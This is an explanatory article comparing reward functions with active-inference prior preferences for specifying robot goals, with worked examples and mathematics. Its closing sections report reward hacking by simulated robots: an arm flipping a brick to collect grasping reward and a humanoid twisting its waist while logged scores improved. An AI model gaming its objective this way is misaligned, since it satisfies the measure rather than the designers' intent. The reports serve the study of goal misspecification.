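# Specifying Robot Goals as Prior Preferences Instead of Rewards

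## What a reward function and a prior preference each tell a robot

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience in the late 2000s, largely through the work of Karl Friston's group in London. It holds that a brain keeps a statistical model of its surroundings, revises its beliefs about the world when sensory input doesn't match its predictions, and moves the body to reduce the mismatch. Roboticists have adopted the theory to build controllers, and it gives them a different way to specify a machine's goal.

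The more familiar way to specify a robot's goal comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a numerical reward to each state, or to each state and action. In active inference, the designer writes a prior preference, a probability distribution fixed before the robot acts. It gives high probability to the observations or states the robot is meant to reach, and the robot acts to make its observations or states match it. Under both methods, the goal as written may differ from what the designer wanted, which is called misspecification. Supporters of active inference hold that preferences make goals easier to write, and some hold that they remove the need for reward design altogether.

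### A cup and a shelf

A designer using reinforcement learning to get a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf might give it 10 points when the cup comes to rest on the shelf, take away 5 if the cup hits the floor, and take away 0.1 for every second that passes. The arm then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total, usually with later points discounted a little. The penalty for dropping the cup equals the penalty for fifty seconds of delay, a trade-off the designer has set, perhaps without noticing.

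Suppose the same arm uses active inference, and its camera can detect the cup in three places. The designer assigns a probability of 0.90 to the shelf, 0.09 to the table and 0.01 to the floor. These must add up to 1, so the designer can raise one only by lowering another. The arm uses the probabilities as a forecast that its own movements have to bring about. They don't specify when the cup should reach the shelf, so a designer who wants it there quickly would have to write a separate preference for each moment or add the clock to the things the robot observes.

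To act on such a forecast, the arm needs a generative model, which is its internal model of how states change and how they produce observations. One part covers the effects of actions. For example, if the gripper opens over the table, the cup ends up on the table. The other part covers the sensors. If the cup is on the shelf, the camera will probably show it there. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, a survey of the field by Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), distinguishes this model from the "generative process", the real arm and kitchen, which can differ from the model. An expert can write the model by hand, or the robot can learn it from data.

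The arm never has direct access to the state of the kitchen, only to sensor readings, so it keeps a belief, which here means a probability distribution q(s) over possible states s. Variational free energy measures how badly the current beliefs and model fit an observation o:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. That term grows as the belief moves away from p(s), the model's expectation before the observation. The other term is the average log probability of the observation under the belief, so F falls when the belief explains the camera image well. If the arm's belief puts the cup on the shelf and the camera shows it on the table, F rises sharply. The arm can lower F by revising the belief, which is perception, or by moving the cup, which is action.

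Planning needs another quantity, because future observations have not happened yet. A policy is a sequence of actions that the robot considers, or a rule for choosing actions, and expected free energy is the score of a policy. Lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]]

Here π is the policy and C marks the prior preference. The averages are over the observations that the model predicts under π. The term with C is small when the policy leads to outcomes that are probable under the preference. The KL term is the expected information gain, or how much the observations are expected to change the robot's beliefs about the state.

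An example with invented numbers shows how the parts trade off. Suppose the model predicts that placing the cup now is certain to put it on the shelf. The arm then learns nothing from the camera image afterwards, and the policy scores 0.11, all of it from the preference. Alternatively, the arm can leave the cup on the table and point its camera behind a cereal box, where a second cup is equally likely to be on the left, in the middle or on the right. The preference covers only the first cup. Leaving that cup on the table adds 2.41 to the score, and getting a clear look at where the second cup is subtracts 1.10. The total is 1.31, which is worse than 0.11, so the arm places the cup.

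If the designer softens the preference to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, placing the cup scores 0.51 and looking behind the box scores 0.11, so the arm looks behind the box. The shelf is still the best outcome and the floor is still the worst, but the preference now has lower precision. Preference precision is how sharply a prior preference concentrates on its target, and it determines how strongly the goal counts against exploration. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, while a soft preference spreads it over several.

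Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, rearrange the same score into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the robot predicts and the prior preference. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that remains about the observations even when the state is known. They also repeat a comparison of the planning robot to a "crooked scientist", who looks for evidence to support a hypothesis chosen beforehand. The robot's hypothesis is that the cup will be on the shelf.

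Many robot arms run in continuous time and do not compare policies. For these arms, the designer specifies a prior preference as a target value, such as a set of joint angles. This preference, called an attractor prior, pulls the robot's belief, and so its body, towards the target. Distance from the target produces prediction error, which the motors act to remove.

### Where the idea came from

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) specifies good behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states and examines whether this is simpler and more flexible than using reward. It tests the approach on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

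They wrote the goal as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the parking place near the top. Then they computed artificial forces that would carry a passive car to that distribution from anywhere on the track. With its own controls off, the simulated agent spent 16 trials learning how the car moves under these forces. They then removed the forces and turned the controls on. The agent still expected to arrive at the parking place, and it acted to make its sensations match that expectation. It reversed, gathered speed, climbed and parked, even against a simulated wind.

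The simulation uses no reward or value function, and in that sense the demonstration works. It is weaker evidence that the approach saves the designer work. Friston and his co-authors chose the target distribution, solved an optimisation problem to build the training world, and gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, which they acknowledged made its task easy. The strength of the learned expectations also mattered. As the experimenters gradually lowered the precision of these expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then wavered at the bottom of the hill, and finally failed to overcome gravity.

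The next papers moved closer to ordinary control theory. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2012) solved the same hill problem without learning a value function, but it gave the agent a cost function. In the same year, Friston's group showed how to absorb reward and cost functions into prior beliefs about how states change and where they end up, in decision problems with hidden states. This removes the separate cost function, but its information remains in the priors. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) described action as minimising the divergence between desired states and the states an agent can attain, which is close to the risk term that planners use now.

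### The dark room

In this theory, an agent acts to avoid surprise, which measures how improbable an observation is under the agent's model. Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, so reducing it limits surprise. By 2009, Friston and colleagues were already hearing from friends the objection that such an agent should find a dark room and stay there. They replied that nobody can stay there for long, because hunger and thirst soon bring surprises.

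*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The theorist poses a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise on raw sensory data, the dark room is its best choice. If it measures surprise against a model of the world, the dark room may no longer be the best choice, but then the model explains the agent's behaviour, and the rule "reduce surprise" does not explain where a suitable model comes from. The physicist accepts that surprise depends on the model and does not see this as a problem. Cave-dwelling animals do well in the dark, while an animal whose model predicts a rich environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) adds that in living things, natural selection builds in some of these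 expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration, and experience shapes others.

This may be good enough as a defence of a theory of life, although the theorist in the dialogue complained that a very wide range of situations would fit the principle. But no process of selection has given a robot arm anything like thirst. If the arm is bolted down facing a blank wall, its predictions will come true for as long as the power stays on. To make it move the cup, somebody has to write into the model that the cup belongs on the shelf. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) explains that the minimum of free energy is a belief that fits the world, and that it also involves bringing about particular sensations only if the model includes preferences.

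Another answer to the dark room comes from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), who point out in *Curious Inferences* that an agent which minimises expected free energy over the long run will take curious actions, and these lead out of dark rooms. The information term in G favours such actions and would turn the arm's camera away from the wall. But information gain is the same whether the cup ends up on the shelf or in the sink. With a flat preference, one that makes every outcome equally probable, the arm would inspect the kitchen until it had little left to learn, and nothing in its score would then favour the shelf.

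### Four ways to supply a preference

So the designer has to get the preference from somewhere. Mazzaglia and colleagues sort the options into four:

- **Over observations.** The designer specifies what the sensors should report, for instance with a photograph of the cup on the shelf. A snapshot of the world in the right condition is all this takes. The difficulty is matching it: a camera image has many thousands of pixels, most of which have nothing to do with the cup, and few artificial systems had used the approach by 2022.
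- **Over internal states.** The designer puts the distribution on the variables inside the robot's model, such as the position of the cup. This presupposes that the designer has the model in advance and understands what its variables stand for. Alternatively, the robot can take a preferred observation and infer the state behind it, a method that researchers have applied in simulation and on real robots.
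- **Through a reward signal.** The designer takes an existing reward function and treats a high reward as a highly probable observation, or sets the log probability of an outcome equal to its reward. Several active inference systems have reused the rewards that come with reinforcement learning benchmarks in this way.
- **By learning.** The robot builds up the preference from its own past experience or from an expert's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from correct behaviour.

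Deriving a prior preference from a reward function is hard to reconcile with the claim that active inference needs no reward function. The preference also inherits any mistakes in the reward function. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe this approach as a way to circumvent the problem of defining preferences, but they note that rewards are also hard to define, so the approach works well only in well-engineered environments. Overall, they judged in 2022 that defining preferences for an artificial agent was "still unresolved for many practical applications".

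### What advocates claim for robots

Arguments for preferences usually start from the problems with rewards. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) ask whether an agent in charge of a thermostat should receive reward only for turning the heating on in winter. Such a rule is easy to get wrong, and if it is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong thing. They argue that active inference bypasses this problem by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, so that what counts as rewarding depends on the agent and not on the environment. The practical consequence, according to Mazzaglia and colleagues, is that an active inference agent would pursue the same preferences in any environment, while in reinforcement learning each environment has to provide its own reward signal. The cup-placing arm could use the same three probabilities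 in a new kitchen, provided that its model could still recognise a shelf there.

*How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics* (Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues, 2022) emphasises transparency. A user can specify the robot's goals as priors in its generative model. The robot plans by working through the consequences of possible actions, so an operator can watch the planning and take back control. A robot that is uncertain about its situation should also look for information before it acts, or ask a person for guidance. Da Costa and colleagues expect industrial robots to work freely in changing conditions "once the designer has specified preferences over the final outcome", but specifying those preferences is still substantial work. They acknowledge that active inference had not yet scaled to high-dimensional problems as far as deep reinforcement learning had.

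Later papers make stronger claims about explanation. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), every difference in behaviour between two such agents is explicit in a difference between their world models. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026) describes models that specify no reward function and combine beliefs with preferences to select actions "in a fully explainable way". These claims are easy to accept for an arm with three possible observations, since anyone can redo the sums, but harder to accept for a robot that learns its model with a neural network. Lanillos and colleagues list interpretability among the things that designers give up when they learn the model this way.

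Wen (2025) makes the boldest version of the argument in *The Missing Reward*, which argues that AI is running into a bottleneck of human labour because engineers must endlessly patch reward functions, and that active inference can remove it. In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently. The indicator turns yellow, which means the mixture has become too acidic. A robot that maximises a reward for speed might pour in concentrated base and splash it. To prevent this, engineers would have to add penalties for spills, overheating and every other hazard they could think of. Under active inference, Wen argues, the agent's preferences already include avoiding spills, and its drive to reduce uncertainty leads it to measure the acidity before correcting it.

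The paper is conceptual, and its laboratory assistant is a written illustration, not an experiment. Wen scores four options: 0.2 for measuring and then adding base slowly, 0.4 for asking a human, 0.6 for adding base at once, and 0.8 for starting again. Behind these scores are five preferences, written as English sentences with weights: keeping corrosive reagents off the bench and the researcher (0.95), preserving enzyme activity (0.90), finishing within thirty minutes (0.85), limiting waste (0.80), and keeping a detailed log (0.75). The weights do not add up to one, so somebody would have to convert them into a probability distribution over outcomes. Somebody also had to think of spills when writing the list. Wen would answer that one short list, together with a good model of the laboratory, covers many hazards that a reward designer would have to penalise one at a time. Whether the model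 can take over that much work from the person who writes the goal has to be tested on robots.

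## When a preference and a reward ask for the same behaviour

Rewards and preferences are mathematically closer than the arguments for active inference suggest. A short formula turns a reward function over a finite set of outcomes into a prior preference, and taking the logarithm of that preference gives a reward function again. But a reward maximiser and an active inference robot may still behave differently, because they use the same numbers in different ways.

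### Converting one goal into the other

To turn rewards into a preference, the designer takes the exponential of each reward and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. This function is a softmax:

p(o | C) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′))

Here r(o) is the reward for outcome o, the sum runs over all the outcomes o′, and β is a positive number that the designer picks. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use this conversion and describe β as a score of how motivated the agent is to reach the most rewarding states. The way back is

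r(o) = (1/β) ln p(o | C) + constant

The reward function for the cup gave 10 points for the shelf, −5 for the floor and nothing for the table. With β = 1, it becomes a preference of 0.99995 for the shelf, about 5 in 100,000 for the table and 3 in 10 million for the floor. With β = 0.1, the same rewards become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. β makes no difference to a robot that only maximises reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. An active inference robot can behave quite differently under the two preferences, just as softening the preference sent the arm's camera behind the cereal box. Anyone who converts a reward function into a preference therefore also has to choose the preference precision, β, which the reward function doesn't determine.

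Converting a preference into a reward leaves a constant undetermined. As *Active Inference* explains, only the differences between log preferences matter, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the preference unchanged. The preference of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 has logarithms of −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. Adding 4.61 to each gives rewards of 4.50, 2.20 and 0. A reward maximiser would act the same on either list in a task of fixed length, but might not in a task that the robot can end early. With the negative list, every extra second lowers the total reward, which favours stopping soon. With the shifted list, extra seconds can raise the total and never lower it, which favours carrying on.

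### Two ways to write the same score

The previous section gave two forms of expected free energy, one with information gain and one with risk and ambiguity. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, set out the steps between the two forms. They start from Bayes' rule, which links the belief after an observation to the belief before it:

q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) = p(o | s) / q(o | π)

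Information gain is the average logarithm of the left side, so it is also the average logarithm of the right side. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, this gives

information gain = H[q(o | π)] − E[H[p(o | s)]]

Substituting this into the form with information gain gives

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − H[q(o | π)] + E[H[p(o | s)]]

The first two terms add up to the divergence between the predicted and the preferred observations, so

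G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)] + E[H[p(o | s)]]

The divergence is the risk and the last term is the ambiguity. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to leave the cup on the shelf or the table, the camera reports the right place nine times in ten, and the preference is 0.7 for a report of "shelf" and 0.3 for "table". The expected log preference is −0.780 and the expected information gain is 0.368, so the score is 0.780 − 0.368 = 0.412. The risk is 0.087 and the ambiguity is 0.325, which also add up to 0.412.

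If the robot sees the state directly, the ambiguity is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes. A policy then scores better just because the robot can't predict its result.

### Placing the cup or tossing it

Suppose the arm always knows where the cup is, and the cup is plastic and can end up only on the shelf or the table. The designer sets a prior preference of 0.7 for the shelf and 0.3 for the table. The arm can place the cup carefully, which always gets it onto the shelf, or toss it, which gets it there 70% of the time.

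Careful placing has a divergence of ln(1/0.7) = 0.357 from the preference, while tossing has a divergence of 0 because its predicted results match the preference exactly. An active inference arm therefore tosses the cup. A reward maximiser that uses the log preference as its reward expects −0.357 from placing and 0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−1.204) = −0.611 from tossing, so it places the cup.

If the designer wrote 0.7 and 0.3 to mean only that the shelf is better than the table, the tossing arm does what the designer wrote and not what the designer wanted. Sharpening the preference helps. Multiplying the log preferences by 5 and rescaling gives about 0.986 and 0.014, and now both methods choose to place the cup:

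| Preference for shelf and table | Action | Divergence (lower is better) | Expected log preference (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.3 | Place | 0.357 | −0.357 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | Toss | 0 | −0.611 |
| 0.986, 0.014 | Place | 0.014 | −0.014 |
| 0.986, 0.014 | Toss | 0.674 | −1.285 |

With these two actions, the active inference arm switches to careful placing once the preferred probability of the shelf passes about 0.885. Even with this sharper preference, the two methods don't always agree, since a more skilful toss that reached the shelf 98.6% of the time would still beat careful placing, with a divergence of 0 compared with 0.014. The methods disagree here only because the arm can gamble. If it could only place the cup on the shelf or on the table, the divergences would be 0.357 and 1.204, and both methods would choose the shelf.

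In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) distinguish "evidence" objectives, which maximise the expected log preference, from "divergence" objectives, which match the whole preference distribution. They gave both the same two-peaked target distribution. The evidence objective concentrated the predicted outcomes in a narrow spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced the target almost exactly.

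Millidge and colleagues connect matching with a habit psychologists have found in people. If one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the worse one about 10% of the time, although they would get more reward by always picking the better one. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the lost reward in a changing world with structure to discover. A robot arm that puts cups away in a familiar kitchen has little to gain from such exploration.

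### Conditions for maximising reward

Da Costa and colleagues prove that active inference maximises reward under certain conditions. They assume a finite set of states and actions, a fixed number of time steps, and a robot that already knows the reward function and how its actions change the world. They then let β grow without limit, which concentrates the preference on the states with the highest reward. In that limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, active inference picks the one with the most varied future states, which leaves more outcomes possible.

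The limit itself is not a useful preference. If the designer assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the cup being on the shelf, every policy that could miss the shelf gets an infinite score, and a cup on the floor counts as no worse than a cup on the table. A usable preference leaves some probability on the other outcomes, and it produces reward-maximising behaviour only if it is sharp enough for the choices the robot faces.

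A further restriction concerns planning. The standard active inference scheme gives each fixed sequence of actions a weight that rises as the sequence's expected free energy falls. It then adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with each action and chooses the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, this scheme maximises reward when the robot plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further.

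In an invented example of the problem, a robot arm has to pick up a mug in two moves. It can nudge the mug, which leaves the handle on the left or the right with equal probability, and then grip it from the correct side, which always works. Or it can steady the mug and grip the rim, which works 60% of the time. The best behaviour is to nudge the mug, look at the handle and then choose a side, but no fixed sequence of actions can include that choice. In a fixed sequence the side has to be set in advance, so starting with the nudge succeeds only half the time, and the standard scheme chooses the rim grip instead.

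Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of active inference, does consider such choices. It works backwards from the last step and assumes the robot will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues show that, for very sharp preferences, this coincides with backward induction, the textbook method for finding reward-maximising decisions, and is optimal over any finite number of steps. The results extend to robots that only partly observe their surroundings, provided they infer the state exactly. The published algorithm generally approximates this inference to save computation, so how much reward it earns depends on how good the approximation is.

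### What the information term is worth

These theorems bring about agreement by making the preference so strong that information gain hardly counts. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks how much the information term helps a robot that is supposed to earn reward. (POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are decision problems in which the agent gets only incomplete evidence about the state.)

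In principle, reinforcement learning needs no separate bonus for information. An optimal reward maximiser with uncertain beliefs already takes into account what it will learn, because better knowledge leads to more reward later. But finding such a policy usually takes too much computation. A cruder planner acts as if it will never receive another observation, so it undervalues gathering information. Wei shows that the standard active inference scheme also plans without regard to future observations, but it adds the expected information gain to its reward, which makes up for part of what the cruder planner loses.

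The main result is an upper limit on regret, the reward that a policy loses compared with the optimal one. Including the information term lowers this limit by an amount proportional to the planning horizon, but the loss from ignoring future observations can grow with the square of the horizon. In Wei's formula, with rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), the improvement offsets about 1% of that loss. The formula gives worst cases, so the actual benefit could be larger, but the theorem doesn't prove that the information term always helps.

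The theorem also depends on how the designer sets the preference. Wei assumes that when the robot behaves optimally, a new observation improves its expected reward, on average, by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. A designer can't easily check this without knowing the optimal behaviour, and Wei advises making the differences in reward large enough. Wei also assumes that every step offers at least 2 units of information, about as much as finding out which of seven equally likely places holds the cup. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many tasks the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the policies hardly differ.

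For someone writing a goal, the most useful part is a rearrangement of the score. If the designer makes the preference from a reward function with precision β, the robot in effect maximises

expected reward + (1/β) × expected information gain

A large β makes the robot a reward maximiser, and a small β can distract it from its task. Sophisticated inference may be more prone to this distraction because its planning already accounts for how future observations will improve later decisions, and the information term then adds further value to the same observations. According to Wei, whether this leads the robot to look around too much depends on its environment. Reinforcement learning designers who add an exploration bonus have to choose its weight, and active inference designers make the same choice when they set the precision of the preference.

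### The dispute over the formula

Researchers still disagree about why a robot should minimise expected free energy in particular. Beren Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), points out that expected free energy doesn't bound future surprise the way variational free energy bounds present surprise. Millidge and colleagues also find that it bounds the divergence objective only under certain conditions. *Active Inference* acknowledges that other formulas are plausible in theory, but keeps the usual one because the alternatives leave out behaviour the book aims to capture, such as curiosity.

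Champion and colleagues also compare four versions of the formula, and the choice between two of them matters most to a designer. One measures risk by comparing predicted observations with preferred ones. The other compares states instead, and its score is never lower. The state version can be derived by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it doesn't yield the form with information gain and expected log preference. The observation version yields all four formulas if the preferences fit the sensor model, but according to Champion and colleagues, nobody has derived it from first principles. Friston's group has shown that the versions coincide in systems with almost no random noise, but this doesn't settle whether they coincide for a robot with an unreliable camera.

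A preference over observations also doesn't always have a matching preference over states. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports the correct one of two states 60% of the time. Suppose the sensor is the arm's camera, and the designer wants it to report "shelf" with probability 0.8. Even if the cup is always on the shelf, the camera will report "shelf" only 60% of the time. The matching preference over states would have to be 2 for the shelf and −1 for the table, which aren't valid probabilities. Only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 for the "shelf" report have a counterpart over states. Converting from states to reports, a preference of 0.9 for the cup being on the shelf becomes a preference of 0.58 for a "shelf" report.

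A robot can work with either version, but a designer can't copy a preference from one program to another without checking whether the numbers describe states or observations. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect, but recognise that states learned by a neural network may be hard to interpret.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, try to supply the missing justification. They derive the score by minimising a variational free energy, so that planning becomes the same kind of calculation as perception. To do this, they add "epistemic priors" to the robot's model. These extra distributions favour plans with varied future states, states with predictable observations, and observations that teach the robot about its model. The derivation works, and in their experiments the added priors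 are enough to produce information-seeking behaviour. But they choose the priors so that the derivation yields the expected free energy, so justifying why a robot should minimise it now requires justifying why a robot should have those priors.

### Treating reward as something the robot observes

A designer can feed the reward signal to the robot as one more observation, as *Active Inference* does, instead of converting the reward function. The arm might get an extra input that is 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise, with a preference of 0.99 for observing 1.

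At first the arm may not know what makes the input read 1. Da Costa and colleagues describe how it can learn this by counting which readings it has received in which states and using the counts to estimate the probability of a reward in each state. While the counts are low, the estimates are uncertain, and the information term gives the arm a reason to try states it knows little about. The arm learns that the shelf matters because it brings the preferred reading, even though the shelf is not part of the preference. Other agents combine a reward signal with preferences they have learned for themselves.

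The approach makes comparisons with reinforcement learning easy, because both kinds of agent can use the same task and signal. *Active Inference* uses it in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid. Without the reward, the active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model. So did a reinforcement learning agent that tracked its own uncertainty, but a simpler one using the common Q-learning method did not.

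However, this does little to avoid reward design, because the designer has only moved the reward function from the robot's objective into its sensor. Somebody still has to decide when the input reads 1. If it reads 1 whenever the cup is within two centimetres of the shelf, the arm will have no preference between a cup balanced on the edge and one standing safely in the middle.

### What each format expresses awkwardly

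Effort is awkward to express as a preference over observations. A reward function can penalize each arm movement directly, but a preference over camera observations rates a gentle movement and a violent one equally if the cup ends up in the same place. The designer could add a sensor for motor torque and prefer low readings, or include the latest action in the state. Da Costa and colleagues use the second method to show that their results cover rewards that depend on actions. Their new state consists of the previous state, the previous action and the current state, so a model with 1,000 states and 10 actions could grow to as many as 10 million states.

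Another option is a prior over actions, which can make actions that take more energy or time less probable from the start. Millidge and colleagues suggest using one to represent the energy that actions take. In the formula of Nuijten and colleagues, the negative logarithm of a plan's prior probability and its expected free energy both count against the plan, with equal weight. To reproduce the reward function's penalty of 0.1 per second, the designer would multiply a plan's prior probability by about 0.61 for every five extra seconds it takes. This works, but part of the goal is then outside the prior preference, and anyone who inspects only the preference will miss it.

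Severe penalties are awkward too, because they require tiny probabilities. With β = 1, an outcome 20 points worse than the best one gets a probability of about 2 in a billion. Few people have a feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, but it changes the robot's score by almost 7 points, more than the penalty for dropping the cup.

If a patrol robot should spend 70% of its time in one corridor and 30% in another, a reward for being in each corridor won't achieve this, because the robot will stay wherever the reward is higher. The designer has to reward the record of past visits or add a bonus for varied behaviour. A preference of 0.7 and 0.3 can express this split directly, and *Active Inference* describes agents that spend time in states in proportion to their preferred probability. But if the robot always knows which corridor an action leads to, it will split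 its time only if its policies can include chance or if the preference covers the whole route. Otherwise, it scores only fixed sequences of actions, and staying in the first corridor for good gives the lowest divergence from the preference.

### Which mistakes survive the conversion

A preference made from a reward function inherits its mistakes about outcomes, because the conversion keeps the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If the designer forgot that the cup could end up in the sink, neither the reward nor the preference will cover that outcome. If the reward depends on a camera reading that only roughly tracks the cup's position, the preference will favour the same reading. The designer can also make these mistakes when writing a preference from scratch, because the equivalent reward function would get the same outcomes wrong.

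Converting rewards into a preference with a softmax removes one kind of reward error. If a designer adds a point to every reward in a task without a fixed length, the robot may take longer than necessary, because each extra step adds a point. The softmax cancels the added point, so the preference stays the same.

The size of the numbers matters more for preferences than for rewards. An ideal reward maximiser behaves the same if every reward is ten times too small, but an active inference robot with the corresponding preference may toss the cup or spend its time looking behind the cereal box. A preference may also specify readings that the sensors can't produce, and uncertain beliefs can raise a plan's risk even when the plan would work.

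Wei mentions a classical theorem of statistics which, on one reading, implies that for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal. So it isn't surprising that preferences can reproduce the behaviour that rewards produce. The theorem doesn't help a designer find the right preference, and we can't tell from the equivalence whether people make fewer mistakes when they write probabilities than when they assign points.

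## How hand-written rewards for robots go wrong

There is at least some evidence of how often people make mistakes when they write reward functions. Researchers have watched trained people write them, checked the ones in published papers, and recorded what robots did to earn rewards.

### The upside-down brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The simplest reward is 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. This reward describes the task correctly, but an arm that starts with random movements almost never stacks the bricks, so it had almost no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore added shaping terms, which reward partial progress. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising the brick at least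 3 cm above the table. It learned the whole task with further terms that grew as it neared the first brick and then the stacking site.

The hand-written reward for teaching a robot arm to stack bricks went wrong in several ways. One version measured the brick's height from the wrong point, its bottom face (DeepMind, 2020). The arm flipped the brick over, which raised that face, and collected the grasping reward without holding the brick up. In another case, the arm never stacked the brick, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Sometimes it also gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical.

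The flipped brick came from an error in the target, because the program measured something other than what the designers wanted. The arm wouldn't let go because the weights were wrong and gave too much reward for holding the brick compared with stacking it. The bad grip came from shaping that changed the task from stacking a brick to grasping it in any way. These categories overlap, and all three mistakes involved shaping terms. Some forms of shaping have been proven to leave the best behaviour unchanged, but improvised ones usually have no such guarantee.

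A prior preference based on the same height measurement would have accepted the flipped brick too. Preferences could more plausibly prevent the other two errors. A robot that plans with a good generative model can work out that it must grasp the brick before stacking it, so the designer doesn't have to reward the grasp. But this advantage comes from planning with a model, and a reward maximiser with an equally good model could also succeed with the plain reward of 1.

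Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the simulator is flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments whose bugs or missing constraints let an agent bypass the task. Rewriting the goal usually won't fix a simulator bug, and a robot given a prior preference instead of a reward could exploit it too.

### What the reward leaves out

A designer can also leave a necessary penalty out of the reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk over rough ground. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist, following settings written for a different robot. The waist then twisted to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step, while the logged figures improved. The twisted robot earned 27.4 points with a fall rate of 2.8%, compared with 25.7 points and 5.3% for the corrected version.

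The robot also crept forward when commanded to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed followed a bell curve, which is flat at the top, so drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the maximum. Any small benefit of stepping forward, such as easier balance, could outweigh the lost reward. Bora removed most of the drift by adding a penalty proportional to speed.

Bell-shaped preferences are common in active inference too, as with the parking place in the mountain car problem, and the logarithm of a bell curve is also flat at the top. If anything else in the robot's score favours a little movement, the robot will settle slightly off target. Raising the preference precision reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

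Bora also wrote a sequence of poses for lifting one leg. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass lay 21 cm to the side of its standing foot, so it couldn't hold the pose without falling. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration failed to produce a one-legged stance. The robot would be just as unable to hold the pose if an attractor prior specified it. These results come from one series of training runs on one simulated robot, so they don't show how common such errors are.

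### Thirty people and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to solve a simple game. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

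Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. One correct answer is 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants used shaping. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 16 people, or 53%, had written a reward that failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

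Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to people's habit of rating how good each state is. Most participants (83%) did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best behaviour under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the values look sensible as ratings of states. Staying earns 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to distant food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 per step.

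A prior preference also rates states, so it may encourage the same habit. The results of Da Costa and colleagues imply that an active inference agent that planned well would also stay at the water if someone turned these four numbers into a sharp enough preference.

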